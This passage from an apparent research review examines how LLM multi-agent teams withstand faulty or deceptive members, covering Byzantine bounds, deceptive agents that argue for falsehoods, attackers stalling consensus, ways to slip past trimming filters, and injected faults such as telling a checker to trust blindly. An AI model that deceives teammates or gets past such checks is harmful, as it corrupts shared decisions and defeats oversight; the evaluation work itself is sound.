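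Zheng and colleagues write that LLM agents often exceed this bound. Their results don't contradict the theorem, which rules out any procedure that guarantees agreement among seven agents no matter what three traitors do. The experiment tested one behaviour, an honest attempt by a weaker model, and measured average accuracy. A procedure could score 90% on average and still not guarantee agreement, because one pattern of lies might defeat it. The tasks also differ, since a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, while an agent can solve a mathematics problem alone.

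Six out of seven is also an odd case for testing the bound, because it leaves only one honest agent and disagreement requires at least two. Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous when there are fewer than f + 2 generals, which is eight when f is six. The case of 14 out of 15 is vacuous for the same reason. A real test would need three to five agents that send conflicting messages, and would check whether the honest agents reach the same answer, as experiments with agreement games do.

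The comparison with "traditional" agents doesn't settle the question either. Those agents had preset answers, and their accuracy was identical before and after the fault-tolerance step. The comparison table pairs traditional teams that had two or three malicious members with LLM teams that had six.

### One deceptive agent in a mixture of seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, also studied seven agents but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They used a mixture of agents, a layered team in which three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the improved answers.

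On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of a mixture. When one agent in the second layer argued for wrong conclusions, the mixture won 37.9%, so a single deceptive agent cancelled the whole gain. That agent ran on the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters. When the mid-sized Mixtral played the deceptive role instead, the win rate fell by 4.5 points rather than 11.3.

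The largest drop Wolf and colleagues reported was on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. In this case, the aggregator saw none of the passage, the other agents each saw only part of it, and the deceptive agent ignored what the first layer had written. One deceptive agent did much less damage when every agent except the aggregator had the full passage.

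They also varied the number of deceptive agents and, unlike Zheng and colleagues, report results for several intermediate numbers. "Promoters" get the normal instructions and a wrong answer labelled as the right one, so they mislead without being told to. "Opposers" also argue against the right answer and may make things up. The table gives accuracy on QuALITY with the full passage and Llama 70B as the aggregator. Without advice from other agents or access to the passage, that model scores 46.2%.

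| Deceptive agents | Placement | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | Second layer | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | All in the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| 3 | Two in the first, one in the second | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | All in the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| 4 | Two in each layer | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 | Both layers | 27.2% | 8.2% |

One promoter lowers the score by one point, which is about the size of the sampling error, so testing only one would have shown almost no effect. Three promoters lower it by between 10 and 31 points. In the second layer, one opposer lowers the score by 9.6 points and three lower it by 33.2, roughly three times as much. On AlpacaEval, the first two deceptive agents in the second layer lower the score by 4.5 and 5.7 points, and the third lowers it by a further 13.4. This larger drop probably occurs because the aggregator then has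 no truthful answers to read.

Placement matters as much as the number of opposers. Three opposers in the first layer do more damage than four split between the layers, even though truthful agents in the second layer have the passage and the right answer. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to deceptive agents in the second layer reading truthful answers from the first, which makes them less able to deceive. When told to ignore those answers, they do more harm.

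With six faulty agents out of seven, Wolf and colleagues report 8.2% and Zheng and colleagues report 100%. The team sizes match, but almost everything else about the designs differs. Wolf and colleagues' opposers try to convince others of a falsehood, whereas Zheng and colleagues' malicious agents try to answer correctly but use a weaker model. An agent with a mathematics problem has everything it needs to check an answer, but the aggregator on QuALITY has to judge arguments about a passage it can't see. In the LLaMA experiments, a classifier trained to recognise right answers decides which agents to trust, while Wolf and colleagues' aggregator has only the text it is given. I expect the missing passage and the intent to deceive to matter most, but nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

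Deception also did more harm than silence would have. When Wolf and colleagues removed one deceptive agent together with its part of the passage, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, even though the team had less information. A test in which a faulty agent only stops answering would not measure this extra harm.

Their most successful defence on QuALITY sorts the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. This brought accuracy back up from 44% to 82%, but they tested it with only one deceptive agent. If two of the three agents in that layer gave similar false answers, the method would tend to discard the truthful answer.

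### Network shapes change places

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of attackers in *NetSafe* before either of these papers appeared. In the published version (2025), the basic team has six agents, one of which defends a wrong answer over ten turns of discussion. The scores count only the normal agents' answers.

With one attacker, the complete graph had the highest accuracy on mathematics, at 85.8%, and the chain scored 83.7%. The chain had the highest accuracy with two to six attackers, and the complete graph fell furthest, from 89.4% with no attackers to 44.3% with five. The gap with one attacker is small, but a designer who tested only that case could choose the shape that copes worst with several. The complete graph probably fell furthest because it lets normal agents correct each other when they are in the majority but exposes each of them to every attacker when they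 aren't.

The paper describes this experiment as expanding the team, which suggests that attackers joined the normal agents rather than replacing them. If so, team size and fault count rose together. Adding normal agents instead of attackers brought little benefit. In a star with one attacker, accuracy on true-or-false factual statements fell from 74.9% to 71.1% as the number of normal agents rose from seven to nine.

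### What a sweep over the fault count holds fixed

A sweep with enough intermediate values can show whether damage grows in proportion to the number of faulty agents, and at what point a team loses its last source of correct information. It can't show how much of that damage comes from the error share, which is how often a faulty agent is wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' published results for teams of seven LLM agents, the number of malicious agents (f) is always six, but the average number of wrong initial answers per question is 2.3 on mathematics and 5.0 on safety in the pilot, and 6 in the LLaMA experiments. The error share of a "malicious" agent therefore more than doubles between the lowest and highest of these figures.

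All three studies also fix the timing, with agents that are faulty from start to finish, so the results don't show what happens when an agent recovers or goes wrong partway through. The length of the run can matter a lot. In *NetSafe*'s star network, one attacker lowered accuracy on factual statements from 95.0% to 88.8% after one exchange and to 66.8% by the tenth turn.

A sweep over the number of faulty agents also doesn't measure how often each number occurs. If each of seven agents is independently faulty with probability 0.10, exactly two are faulty in 12.4% of runs and exactly six in about six runs per million. The result at two therefore matters much more than the result at six when faults are independent accidents. An attacker, or a flaw in a model that all the agents share, could make six far more likely. An overall failure rate has to weight the result at each fault count by the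 probability of that count.

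## Teams that must agree over several rounds

Some tasks have no right answer until the team picks one, unlike a mathematics problem, which an agent can solve alone. If several agents have to use the same file format, for example, any common format may do, but the work stalls until they agree. A faulty agent can ruin such a task by keeping the others from agreeing, even if it convinces no one of anything false.

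Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, turned this situation into a game about a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the team has to settle on one of those numbers. No agent gains anything from a particular outcome. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent reads a summary of the previous round, with each agent's number and a shortened version of its reasons.
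2. Every agent proposes a number and gives reasons, which go to all the others.
3. Every agent votes to stop or to continue.

The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Byzantine agents have no starting number and may propose anything, but each must send the same message to everyone, which makes them weaker than standard Byzantine agents.

### Validity and liveness

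Berdoz and colleagues judge each run on two properties. Validity requires all honest agents to end with the same number and at least one of them to have started with it. Liveness requires the team to reach a decision. A run counts as valid consensus if it has both properties, as invalid consensus if the team stops without a valid number, and as no consensus if time runs out.

Other researchers use "valid" more loosely. Suppose three honest agents start at 10, 20 and 42 and settle on their average, 24. Berdoz and colleagues would call this invalid because nobody started with 24. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), which studies simple programs that average numbers, would accept any result within the range of the honest starting values. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), a follow-up that adapts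 the game, would accept even 50, because it checks only that the honest agents hold the same number. Its test therefore can't detect an attacker who leads the whole team to a number the attacker chose.

Even without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of Berdoz and colleagues' 600 runs ended in valid consensus. Teams running on Qwen3-14B reached it in 67.4% of runs, and teams on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Both are small open-weight models, and the gap between them suggests that stronger models would agree more often. The success rate also fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

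Prompt wording also mattered. Qwen3-14B teams reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when the prompt mentioned that some agents might be Byzantine, and in 75.4% when it didn't. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning attackers does harm. However, the second prompt also includes an assurance that all agents are honest and an instruction to trust them, which may account for part of the gain. Either way, the result supports the worry, raised about Huang and colleagues' Challenger prompt, that a warning about a saboteur can hurt a team that has none.

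### Adding one to four Byzantine agents

Berdoz and colleagues then took eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and added one to four Byzantine agents, so the Byzantine share of the team ranged from 1/9 to 1/3. They report that adding a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. They add on their project page that many settings ended in timeouts. They ran each setting only 25 times, so a setting with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 13%.

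The Byzantine agents mostly kept the team from deciding and seldom led it to agree on an invalid number. The design makes this outcome likely, because these agents are told to prevent agreement and they win if time runs out. An attacker who wanted the team to pick a specific number, such as 50, might have produced more invalid decisions.

The stopping rule also helps the attackers. Two thirds of all agents must vote to stop, and the Byzantine agents are told that voting to continue is usually best. The table shows what happens if they never vote to stop.

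| Byzantine agents | Team size | Stop votes needed | Honest agents who can hold out without blocking a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going even if all eight honest agents have held the same number for several rounds. The honest agents' instructions may encourage this hesitation, because one rule requires all agents to propose the same number and vote to stop. A Byzantine agent has no reason to do so, although the voting prompt adds that Byzantine agents may never agree. A lower threshold for stopping would let more teams finish, but some would stop too early.

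These teams satisfy the 3f + 1 bound with up to three Byzantine agents, so some algorithm could guarantee agreement. However, agents following a prompt may not behave like that algorithm.

### Trimming extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas tested whether a classical algorithm could close this gap. They used 15 honest agents running on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and added Byzantine agents instructed to push the number up or down. Before the honest agents saw the proposals, software removed the f lowest and f highest, where f was the number of Byzantine agents.

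Without this filter, agreement became steadily rarer as the number of Byzantine agents rose, and teams failed well before reaching eight such agents, the number that exceeds the 3f + 1 bound. With the filter, nearly all runs ended in agreement, even beyond the bound. Anand and Pappas point out that their attackers propose extreme values, which are the ones the filter removes. An attacker who proposed plausible numbers in the middle could get past it.

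The number of Byzantine agents is rarely known in practice, so they also fixed f at six when the true number was zero, two or four. Over ten runs per setting, all runs with the filter ended in agreement, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without it. Since the filter helped even when there were no attackers, many of the failures without it probably came from the honest agents' own difficulty in converging, which becomes easier when each agent sees only a few central values.

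Overestimating f is less safe when agents can't all see each other, because it can prevent agreement even when no agent is faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of nine honest agents in two groups, one of four and one of five. Agents within a group are all connected, but each has at most two neighbours in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 10 and the other at 40, and each agent guards against two attackers by discarding up to two values above its own and up to two below. Every agent then discards everything it receives from the other group, so its value never changes and the two groups never agree.

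### Which agents are faulty

If every agent in a team of identical agents can write to every other, it doesn't matter which ones are faulty, but in a sparser network it can matter a great deal. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of limit. An F-total limit allows at most F faulty agents in the whole network. An F-local limit allows any number in total, as long as no reliable agent has more than F faulty neighbours.

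Take six agents in a ring, each of which exchanges messages only with the two next to it:

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|           |
6 --- 5 --- 4
```

Let F be 1, so that a reliable agent may have one faulty neighbour but not two.

| Faulty agents | f | Faulty neighbours of the reliable agents | Within the 1-local limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | One each for 3 and 6, none for 4 and 5 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | One each for 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
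| 1 and 3 | 2 | Two for 2, one each for 4 and 6, none for 5 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | One each for 5 and 6 | Yes |

When agents 1 and 3 are faulty, agent 2 hears only from faulty agents. Two faulty agents can therefore break a limit that four faulty agents in a row would not. Of the 15 possible pairs, the six with exactly one agent between them break the limit. A test that picked two faulty agents at random would break it in 40% of its runs, and the average score would hide the difference between good and bad placements.

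The number of faulty neighbours an agent has should also be compared with the number of sound ones. A star with one faulty agent meets the 1-local limit whether that agent is at the hub or the edge, but a faulty hub is the only neighbour of every other agent. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) compare an attacker at the hub of a star with one at the edge and one in a complete network in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. They find that a single stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a whole team's opinion, and that an agent's influence depends largely on which agents are connected to each other.

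To explain such differences, they use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. If an agent gives all its neighbours equal weight, its belief after each round is

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × neighbours' average belief.

Here γ measures how stubbornly the agent holds to its starting belief, and α how much weight it gives to its current one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team of six has one attacker, whose belief never changes, and that the five sound agents have γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. If the attacker is the hub, an edge agent with starting belief s settles at a belief b that satisfies

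b = 0.2 × s + 0.4 × b + 0.4 × attacker's belief.

Solving for b gives one third of s plus two thirds of the attacker's belief. The same calculation gives the attacker a weight of 29% in a complete network and 15% on average at the edge of a star. In this example, the attacker has more than four times as much influence at the hub as at the edge, although f is one in both cases.

A test report should therefore state how many neighbours each reliable agent has and how many of them are faulty. The appendix of *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* lists placing faulty agents at random, in the best-connected positions and at the periphery. Testing all three would be a reasonable minimum for any network that isn't complete.

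### Filtering answers by the receiver's own judgement

Lee and colleagues apply the F-local limit to teams that answer questions. They count an agent as Byzantine if it makes an error in any round, even by accident. They call an accidentally faulty agent a temporary Byzantine agent because, unlike an adversarial one, it may correct itself during the discussion.

Taken literally, "in any round" covers many agents. The main mathematics test used four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, with F set to 3. If the models' initial errors were independent, more than three of the seven agents would start out wrong on about 40% of the questions, exceeding the limit in a complete network before any discussion. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all strong models as reliable, whatever they answer.

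Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives, after solving the problem independently.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F, starting with the lowest.
5. It revises its answer using those that remain, and the process repeats from the second step.

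A sender can't raise its own score by claiming to be certain, as it could with the confidence weighting in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. But six rounds with seven agents take 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

The method also needs a well-connected network, because an agent that discards messages from F neighbours must have other neighbours left. Lee and colleagues require (F + 1)-robustness, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding messages then can't split the network into isolated parts. They also show that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But this guarantee helps little if the agent scores answers inaccurately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge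 that an overconfident weak agent may discard the correct answers it receives.

The method was compared with confidence weighting. In each round, the adversary sent a saved answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives results for complete networks of seven agents. The last row comes from a different team, with three adversaries and four strong agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

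| Questions | Strong agents' accuracy, confidence weighting | Strong agents' accuracy, Self-Anchored Consensus | Majority of honest agents right, weighting / consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 49% / 78% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 17% / 83% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 0% / 77% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 10% / 93% |

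Self-Anchored Consensus does much better against this attack. In these four tests, though, it mainly limits the damage from talking to unreliable agents, and the strong agents would have done slightly better without discussion. On HMMT-25, four of the seven agents were right on every problem from the start, so a majority vote on the initial answers would have scored 100%. With small open-weight models, the method did improve accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500, from 68% to 72% for strong agents and from 42% to 55% for weak ones.

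The attack is also fairly easy to resist, since any competent agent should give a low score to an answer to a different question. The deceptive agents in Wolf and colleagues' experiments argued for plausible wrong answers, which are harder to filter out. Lee and colleagues list testing only one type of attack among their limitations.

In another experiment, they replaced the weak agents with adversaries one at a time, raising the number of adversaries from one to three. In a complete network, the majority of honest agents was right on 87%, 83% and 93% of 30 problems. Lee and colleagues take the lack of a steady decline as consistent with their theory. But they counted three Byzantine agents in the team each time, so the experiment varied only the mix of faults and not the total.

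None of these experiments tests the F-local limit separately from the F-total limit. F is 3 and the team has only three Byzantine agents, so no reliable agent can have more than three Byzantine neighbours. The networks are also dense, with at least 18 of the 21 possible links. A test of the local limit would need more than F faulty agents in a larger, sparser network, spread out in some runs and clustered around the same reliable agent in others.

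### Runs that never settle

Lee and colleagues stop every discussion after six rounds, so no team can time out, but the agents may still be changing their answers when it ends. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, the strong agents' accuracy in a complete network was 69.9%, 77.4%, 69.9%, 78.1%, 68.7% and 79.4% in rounds one to six. Stopping one round earlier would have lowered the result by almost 11 percentage points. The final score alone does not show this, so a test with a fixed number of rounds should also report how many agents changed their answer in the last round.

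When teams decide for themselves when to stop, the score depends on how the tester treats unfinished runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish, and 57 of those end in a correct decision. The team's accuracy is 95% if only finished runs count and 57% if all runs do. Faults can make the first figure especially misleading, because a faulty agent that mainly stalls runs in which the team was already struggling may even raise accuracy among finished runs. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, invalid decisions were rare, so a test that ignored timeouts would miss most of the harm.

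A timeout can also mean that a team was slow rather than stuck. Rerunning some of the unfinished cases with a higher round limit helps tell the two apart. Anand and Pappas did this for their unfiltered teams, with limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. With six Byzantine agents, none of the 30 runs ended in agreement at any limit, so more time alone was unlikely to help.

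## Fault types injected singly and in combination

Testers must choose what the faulty agents do wrong as well as how many there are. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three teams, one type per run. However, one type combines two faults in different agents, and it produced the lowest scores in the study.

MetaGPT again wrote code for the 164 HumanEval problems. Camel worked through 251 shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The third team, Table-Critic, answered 400 questions about tables. Its generator proposes an answer and a judge checks it. If the judge finds a mistake, other agents criticise and refine the answer. Each team ran once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model.

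### Fifteen types of fault

Jia and colleagues inject faults in three ways. Prompt modification changes what agents read at the start, either their standing instructions or the user's task. Response rewriting alters an agent's output before it reaches another agent or a tool. GPT-5-mini makes the changes that require understanding the text, and ordinary software makes the others, which cut or garble the output. Message routing changes who receives a message and how often, but not its content.

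| Category | Fault types | Injected by |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan that can't be carried out; missing critical information | Response rewriting |
| Memory | Deleted conversation history; context cut too short | Response rewriting |
| Reasoning | Invented facts (hallucination) | Response rewriting |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter values; malformed parameters | Response rewriting |
| Configuration | Role ambiguity (an agent gets two conflicting roles); blind trust (an agent must accept a colleague's output unchecked) | Prompt modification |
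| Instruction | Contradictory task; vague task | Prompt modification |
| Communication | Message returned to its sender; message repeated many times; message sent to the wrong agents | Message routing |

Of these types, the two instruction faults lie in the user's task, and the three communication faults lie in the software that delivers messages. No agent is faulty in these five types, so the fault count f is zero. A test can therefore cover many types of fault with few or no faulty agents.

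### Robustness, detection and repair

The main measure is the robustness score, the fraction of tasks solved without faults that the team still solves with a given fault:

robustness score = tasks still solved with the fault / tasks solved without faults.

With GPT-5 and no faults, Table-Critic answered 348 of its 400 questions (87%) correctly. A robustness score of 6.3% means that it still answered 22 of those 348 correctly with faults injected.

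Three further rates describe what happened during the run:

- The detection rate is the share of injected tasks in which the team notices a problem and responds with some fault-tolerant behaviour.
- The local-repair rate is the share of those tasks in which the response corrects the injected fault.
- The final-success rate is the share of those tasks that the team goes on to solve.

Jia and colleagues interpret a gap between the rates of local repair and final success as a sign of damage that outlasts the repair, such as lost context. For faults in tool use, local repair was 100% in every team, while final success is known only to have exceeded 61%. But a team that often fails without any fault would show a similar gap.

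A detection rate of 100% doesn't mean that any agent noticed the fault. When the injected fault was blind trust, the rate was 100% in all three teams, although MetaGPT and Camel solved none of the tasks. Jia and colleagues explain that a corrupted system prompt always triggers a response at the level of the prompt.

### Communication faults and blind trust

The table gives robustness scores for five kinds of fault in two of the teams.

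| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Communication faults | Above 93% | Not tested |
| Plan that can't be carried out | 55.9% with GPT-5, 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 | Above 89% |
| Role ambiguity | 24.0% to 31.7% | 79.3% with GPT-5, 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague task | At most 13.7% | 16.7% to 40.5% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6.3% with GPT-5, 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that communication faults are the least destructive category, but they could inject these faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two teams had no communication module. MetaGPT's software removes duplicate messages and lets each agent receive messages only from relevant agents, so it stops these faults before an agent has to reason about them. The result shows that this filtering works, but provides little evidence about the effect of messages with false content.

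The low scores for contradictory and vague tasks are partly due to missing information, so some of the loss would remain even if every agent worked perfectly. For example, one mutation replaces a request to sort by revenue in descending order with a request to organise the data appropriately. The team can then only guess the required order or ask the user, and Jia and colleagues found that some systems gave agents no way to ask.

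MetaGPT's weakness against bad plans fits Huang and colleagues' finding that chains cope badly when no agent checks upstream work. Table-Critic checks and revises its answers, which probably explains much of its higher score. But the two teams also do different tasks, so the gap of 33 points or more doesn't measure the effect of structure alone.

### Blind trust corrupts two agents

Blind trust sounds like a single fault, an instruction to accept another agent's output as true. In Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues made two changes:

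1. They told the judge to trust the generator's output unconditionally.
2. They injected errors into the generator's reasoning.

The first change disables the judge's check, which would normally catch the second, so the run has two faulty agents (f = 2). Either fault alone would probably do less damage, because a trusting judge does little harm when the generator is right, and a working judge can send a wrong answer back for correction. To separate the effects, a tester needs four conditions: no fault, only the judge corrupted, only the generator corrupted, and both corrupted. The blind-trust result compares the no-fault condition with the one where both are corrupted.

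The score of 0% in MetaGPT probably also involves a second fault. The robustness score counts only tasks the team had previously solved, and an instruction to trust colleagues can't by itself make their correct work wrong. If the upstream agents had produced their usual output, the team should still have solved some of the tasks.

DeepSeek-V3's higher score in Table-Critic is surprising because it is the weaker model. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to obedience. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and stopped checking, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the wrong reasoning anyway. This explanation is plausible and resembles the problem with AutoTransform, where a model that followed malicious instructions more reliably looked less robust. However, one supporting figure is doubtful. They write that the judge accepted wrong reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failed cases,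 but this is exactly 100% minus the robustness score of 6.32%, so it may be the failure rate rather than a separate measurement of the judge's behaviour.

A faulty checker is worth testing as a separate condition because it changes the effect of every other fault. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) includes a validator that accepts a wrong result with probability 0.65. The paper groups this validator with conditions that change the system's assumptions, separately from the ordinary faults, which add noise.

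### Why a test needs a fault-free rerun

Jia and colleagues ran each task once without faults and used the tasks that passed as the denominator of the robustness score. This makes a team look fragile if its results vary from run to run.

Suppose a team passes each of 100 tasks with probability 0.80. It passes about 80 in the first run. If it attempts those 80 again, still without faults, it passes about 64, which gives a robustness score of 64 / 80 = 80%. A tester who had injected a harmless fault in the second run would therefore report a loss of 20 points.

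Real tasks differ in difficulty. If task i passes with probability p_i, independently in each run, the expected score for a fault-free rerun is approximately

Σ p_i² / Σ p_i.

If half the tasks always pass and half pass 60% of the time, the average pass rate is again 80%, but the expected pass rate when rerunning the tasks that passed once is (1 + 0.36) / (1 + 0.60) = 85%. Those tasks are easier than average, so their rerun pass rate is at least as high as the average for all tasks. It reaches 100% only if each task always passes or always fails. Apart from sampling error, the fault-free average pass rate is therefore a lower limit on the rerun pass rate.

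This changes how to read some of the scores above. Table-Critic with DeepSeek-V3 solved 78.3% of its tasks without faults, so its score of 91.1% under role ambiguity is compatible with no harm. With GPT-5, the baseline was 87.0% and the score was 79.3%, which suggests a real loss of at least eight points. Camel's baselines were 33.0% and 37.8%, so its scores of 61% to 70% under role ambiguity could reflect a large loss or none, depending on how consistently it solved the same tasks. Run-to-run variation can't explain the collapse under blind trust, because a fault-free rerun of Table-Critic with GPT-5 would not plausibly score as low as 6.3%.

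The simplest remedy is to run every task several times with and without the fault and compare the average pass rates. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs for each of 218 tasks, where the fault is two flipped bits in one of the model's weights. Keeping all tasks in the comparison also makes it possible to detect when a fault raises the score, as occasionally happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The robustness score can't show such gains because it leaves out every task that failed the first time.

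Fault-free runs also help explain failures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, some agents gave plausible answers without evidence from their tools, even when no faults were injected. The rule for detecting such answers flagged 21 cases in one fault-free condition and 16 in another, and in two of the three agent frameworks the count was identical with and without faults. Without the fault-free runs, a tester might blame all such answers on broken tools. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also matches faulty and fault-free runs on the same input, so that a tester can look for where they diverge.

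### Finding several faulty components

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested faults both separately and together. Their main team simulates a clinic in which children with cerebral palsy train with a walking robot. Three LLM agents act as doctor, chief of rehabilitation and physiotherapist. There are five elemental faults:

- The doctor under-reports pain and dismisses the suitable treatment plan.
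- The chief of rehabilitation chooses the right plan but makes it too intense.
- The physiotherapist recommends too many sessions and too high a starting intensity.
- The robot's sensor reports a false deficit.
- A parent presses for more sessions than the protocol allows.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each fault alone, nine of the ten possible pairs, and all five together, with ten trials of each. Only three of the five faulty components are agents, so f is three in the five-fault case.

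The outcome was fault attribution, or naming the components where the faults originated. In the most accurate version of POIROT, each agent reviews the session, assesses its own behaviour and that of the other agents, and votes privately. Software adds up the votes. For comparison, a single evaluator reads the whole log. An answer is correct only if it names all the faulty components and no others.

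| Model | Single evaluator, one fault | Single evaluator, several faults | Independent votes, one fault | Independent votes, several faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32% | 10% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 19% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% | 4% | 58% | 17% |

Accuracy was lower with several faults than with one for every model and both methods. Some of this drop would occur even with random guessing. The vote-counting software is given how many of the seven components to name, so a random choice would be right once in 7 attempts with one fault but only once in 21 with two or five. The single evaluator has to work out the number itself, so the comparison somewhat favours voting.

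Some pairs of faults gave very different results from what the single-fault trials would suggest. With DeepSeek, voting correctly identified the physiotherapist's fault and the sensor's fault in all ten trials each when they were injected separately, but never identified both when they were injected together. Across all models and methods, only one attempt in 150 got this pair right. The physiotherapist works from the sensor's readings, and the instructions tell voters to name the root cause, so the agents may have mistaken the physiotherapist's own fault for a consequence of bad data.

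The doctor's fault shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek's votes identified it in three of ten trials when it occurred alone, but identified both faults in eight of ten when the sensor was faulty too. This difference is probably due more to the scoring than to the agents, because with two faults the software names the two components with the most votes, so the doctor only has to come second.

These results don't measure team success, because a team might choose a safe treatment even if no one can name the faulty agent, or prescribe a harmful one and then name every faulty component. Every clinic session contained at least one fault, so the experiment can't show how often voting would flag a component as faulty when none was.

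In a second team, which simulates a trading firm with twelve agents, each session had one injected fault. The team also had faults that nobody injected, including a data feed that returned financial results from after the simulated date. With DeepSeek, agents voting independently identified the injected fault in 85% of sessions. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, accuracy fell to 36%, because many of them also blamed the analyst who used the faulty feed. A test meant to have a single fault therefore had a second one that changed the result. Failures that occur without any injected fault can also contain a second, independent fault.

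### When two faults do more damage together

To compare separate and combined faults, one needs a measure of how they interact. For two faults A and B,

interaction = joint loss − (loss from A alone + loss from B alone).

Each loss is the drop in success rate from the same fault-free baseline. In the five-agent example, one faulty agent lowers the success rate by 0.10 and two lower it by 0.40, so the interaction is 0.40 − (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. The interaction is positive when the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, and negative when it is smaller.

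Faults that work independently don't always have an interaction of zero. Suppose a team always succeeds without faults, and each of two faults independently ruins half the runs. Together they ruin 75%, since a run can only fail once, so the interaction is 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25. For this reason, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, multiply instead of adding. Their observed-to-expected ratio is

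(accuracy with both × baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with A × accuracy with B).

A ratio of 1 means each fault removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present. A ratio below 1 means each fault removes a larger proportion when the other is present.

Luo and colleagues measured these effects on task success, but not in a team of working agents. An LLM doctor questioned a simulated patient and then made a diagnosis. The patient could invent symptoms, withhold information, answer incoherently, deny findings or dominate the conversation. The study used 85 cases and five doctor models, which averaged 78.8% accuracy with a cooperative patient. The table gives losses in percentage points, calculated from the five models' averages.

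| Patient's behaviour | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 32.2 | 38.6 | +6.4 |
| Fabricating and incoherent | 20.0 | 37.9 | +17.9 |
| Fabricating and denying | 32.7 | 41.4 | +8.7 |
| Withholding and dominant | 18.1 | 11.5 | −6.6 |
| Withholding and incoherent | 7.5 | 9.6 | +2.1 |
| Withholding and denying | 20.2 | 18.8 | −1.4 |

With incoherence alone, accuracy was 2.4 points higher than at baseline, but adding incoherence to fabrication raised the accuracy loss from 22.4 to 37.9 points. A tester who ran each fault alone and then dropped the harmless ones would have missed this interaction, the largest in the table. Withholding information and dominating the conversation had a negative interaction, meaning that their combined loss was smaller than the sum of their separate losses, perhaps because both hide some of the same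 facts.

With 425 dialogues per condition, the standard error of an interaction is roughly 4 to 5 points, assuming the dialogues are independent. The interaction between fabrication and incoherence is clearly larger than that, but the two smallest interactions in the table could easily be zero. The ratio of observed to expected values was 0.70 to 0.81 for the three pairs that include fabrication and 0.97 to 1.09 for the other pairs.

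One case shows how such an interaction can arise. A patient had a harmless form of vertigo brought on by moving the head. All five doctors diagnosed it correctly when the patient only fabricated information and when the patient only withheld it. When the patient did both, exaggerating how long the episode had lasted and hiding the facts that would have exposed the exaggeration, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Blind trust works in a similar way, since another fault introduces an error and blind trust removes the means of catching it. Both faults in the vertigo case were in the same informant, so faults can interact even when f is one.

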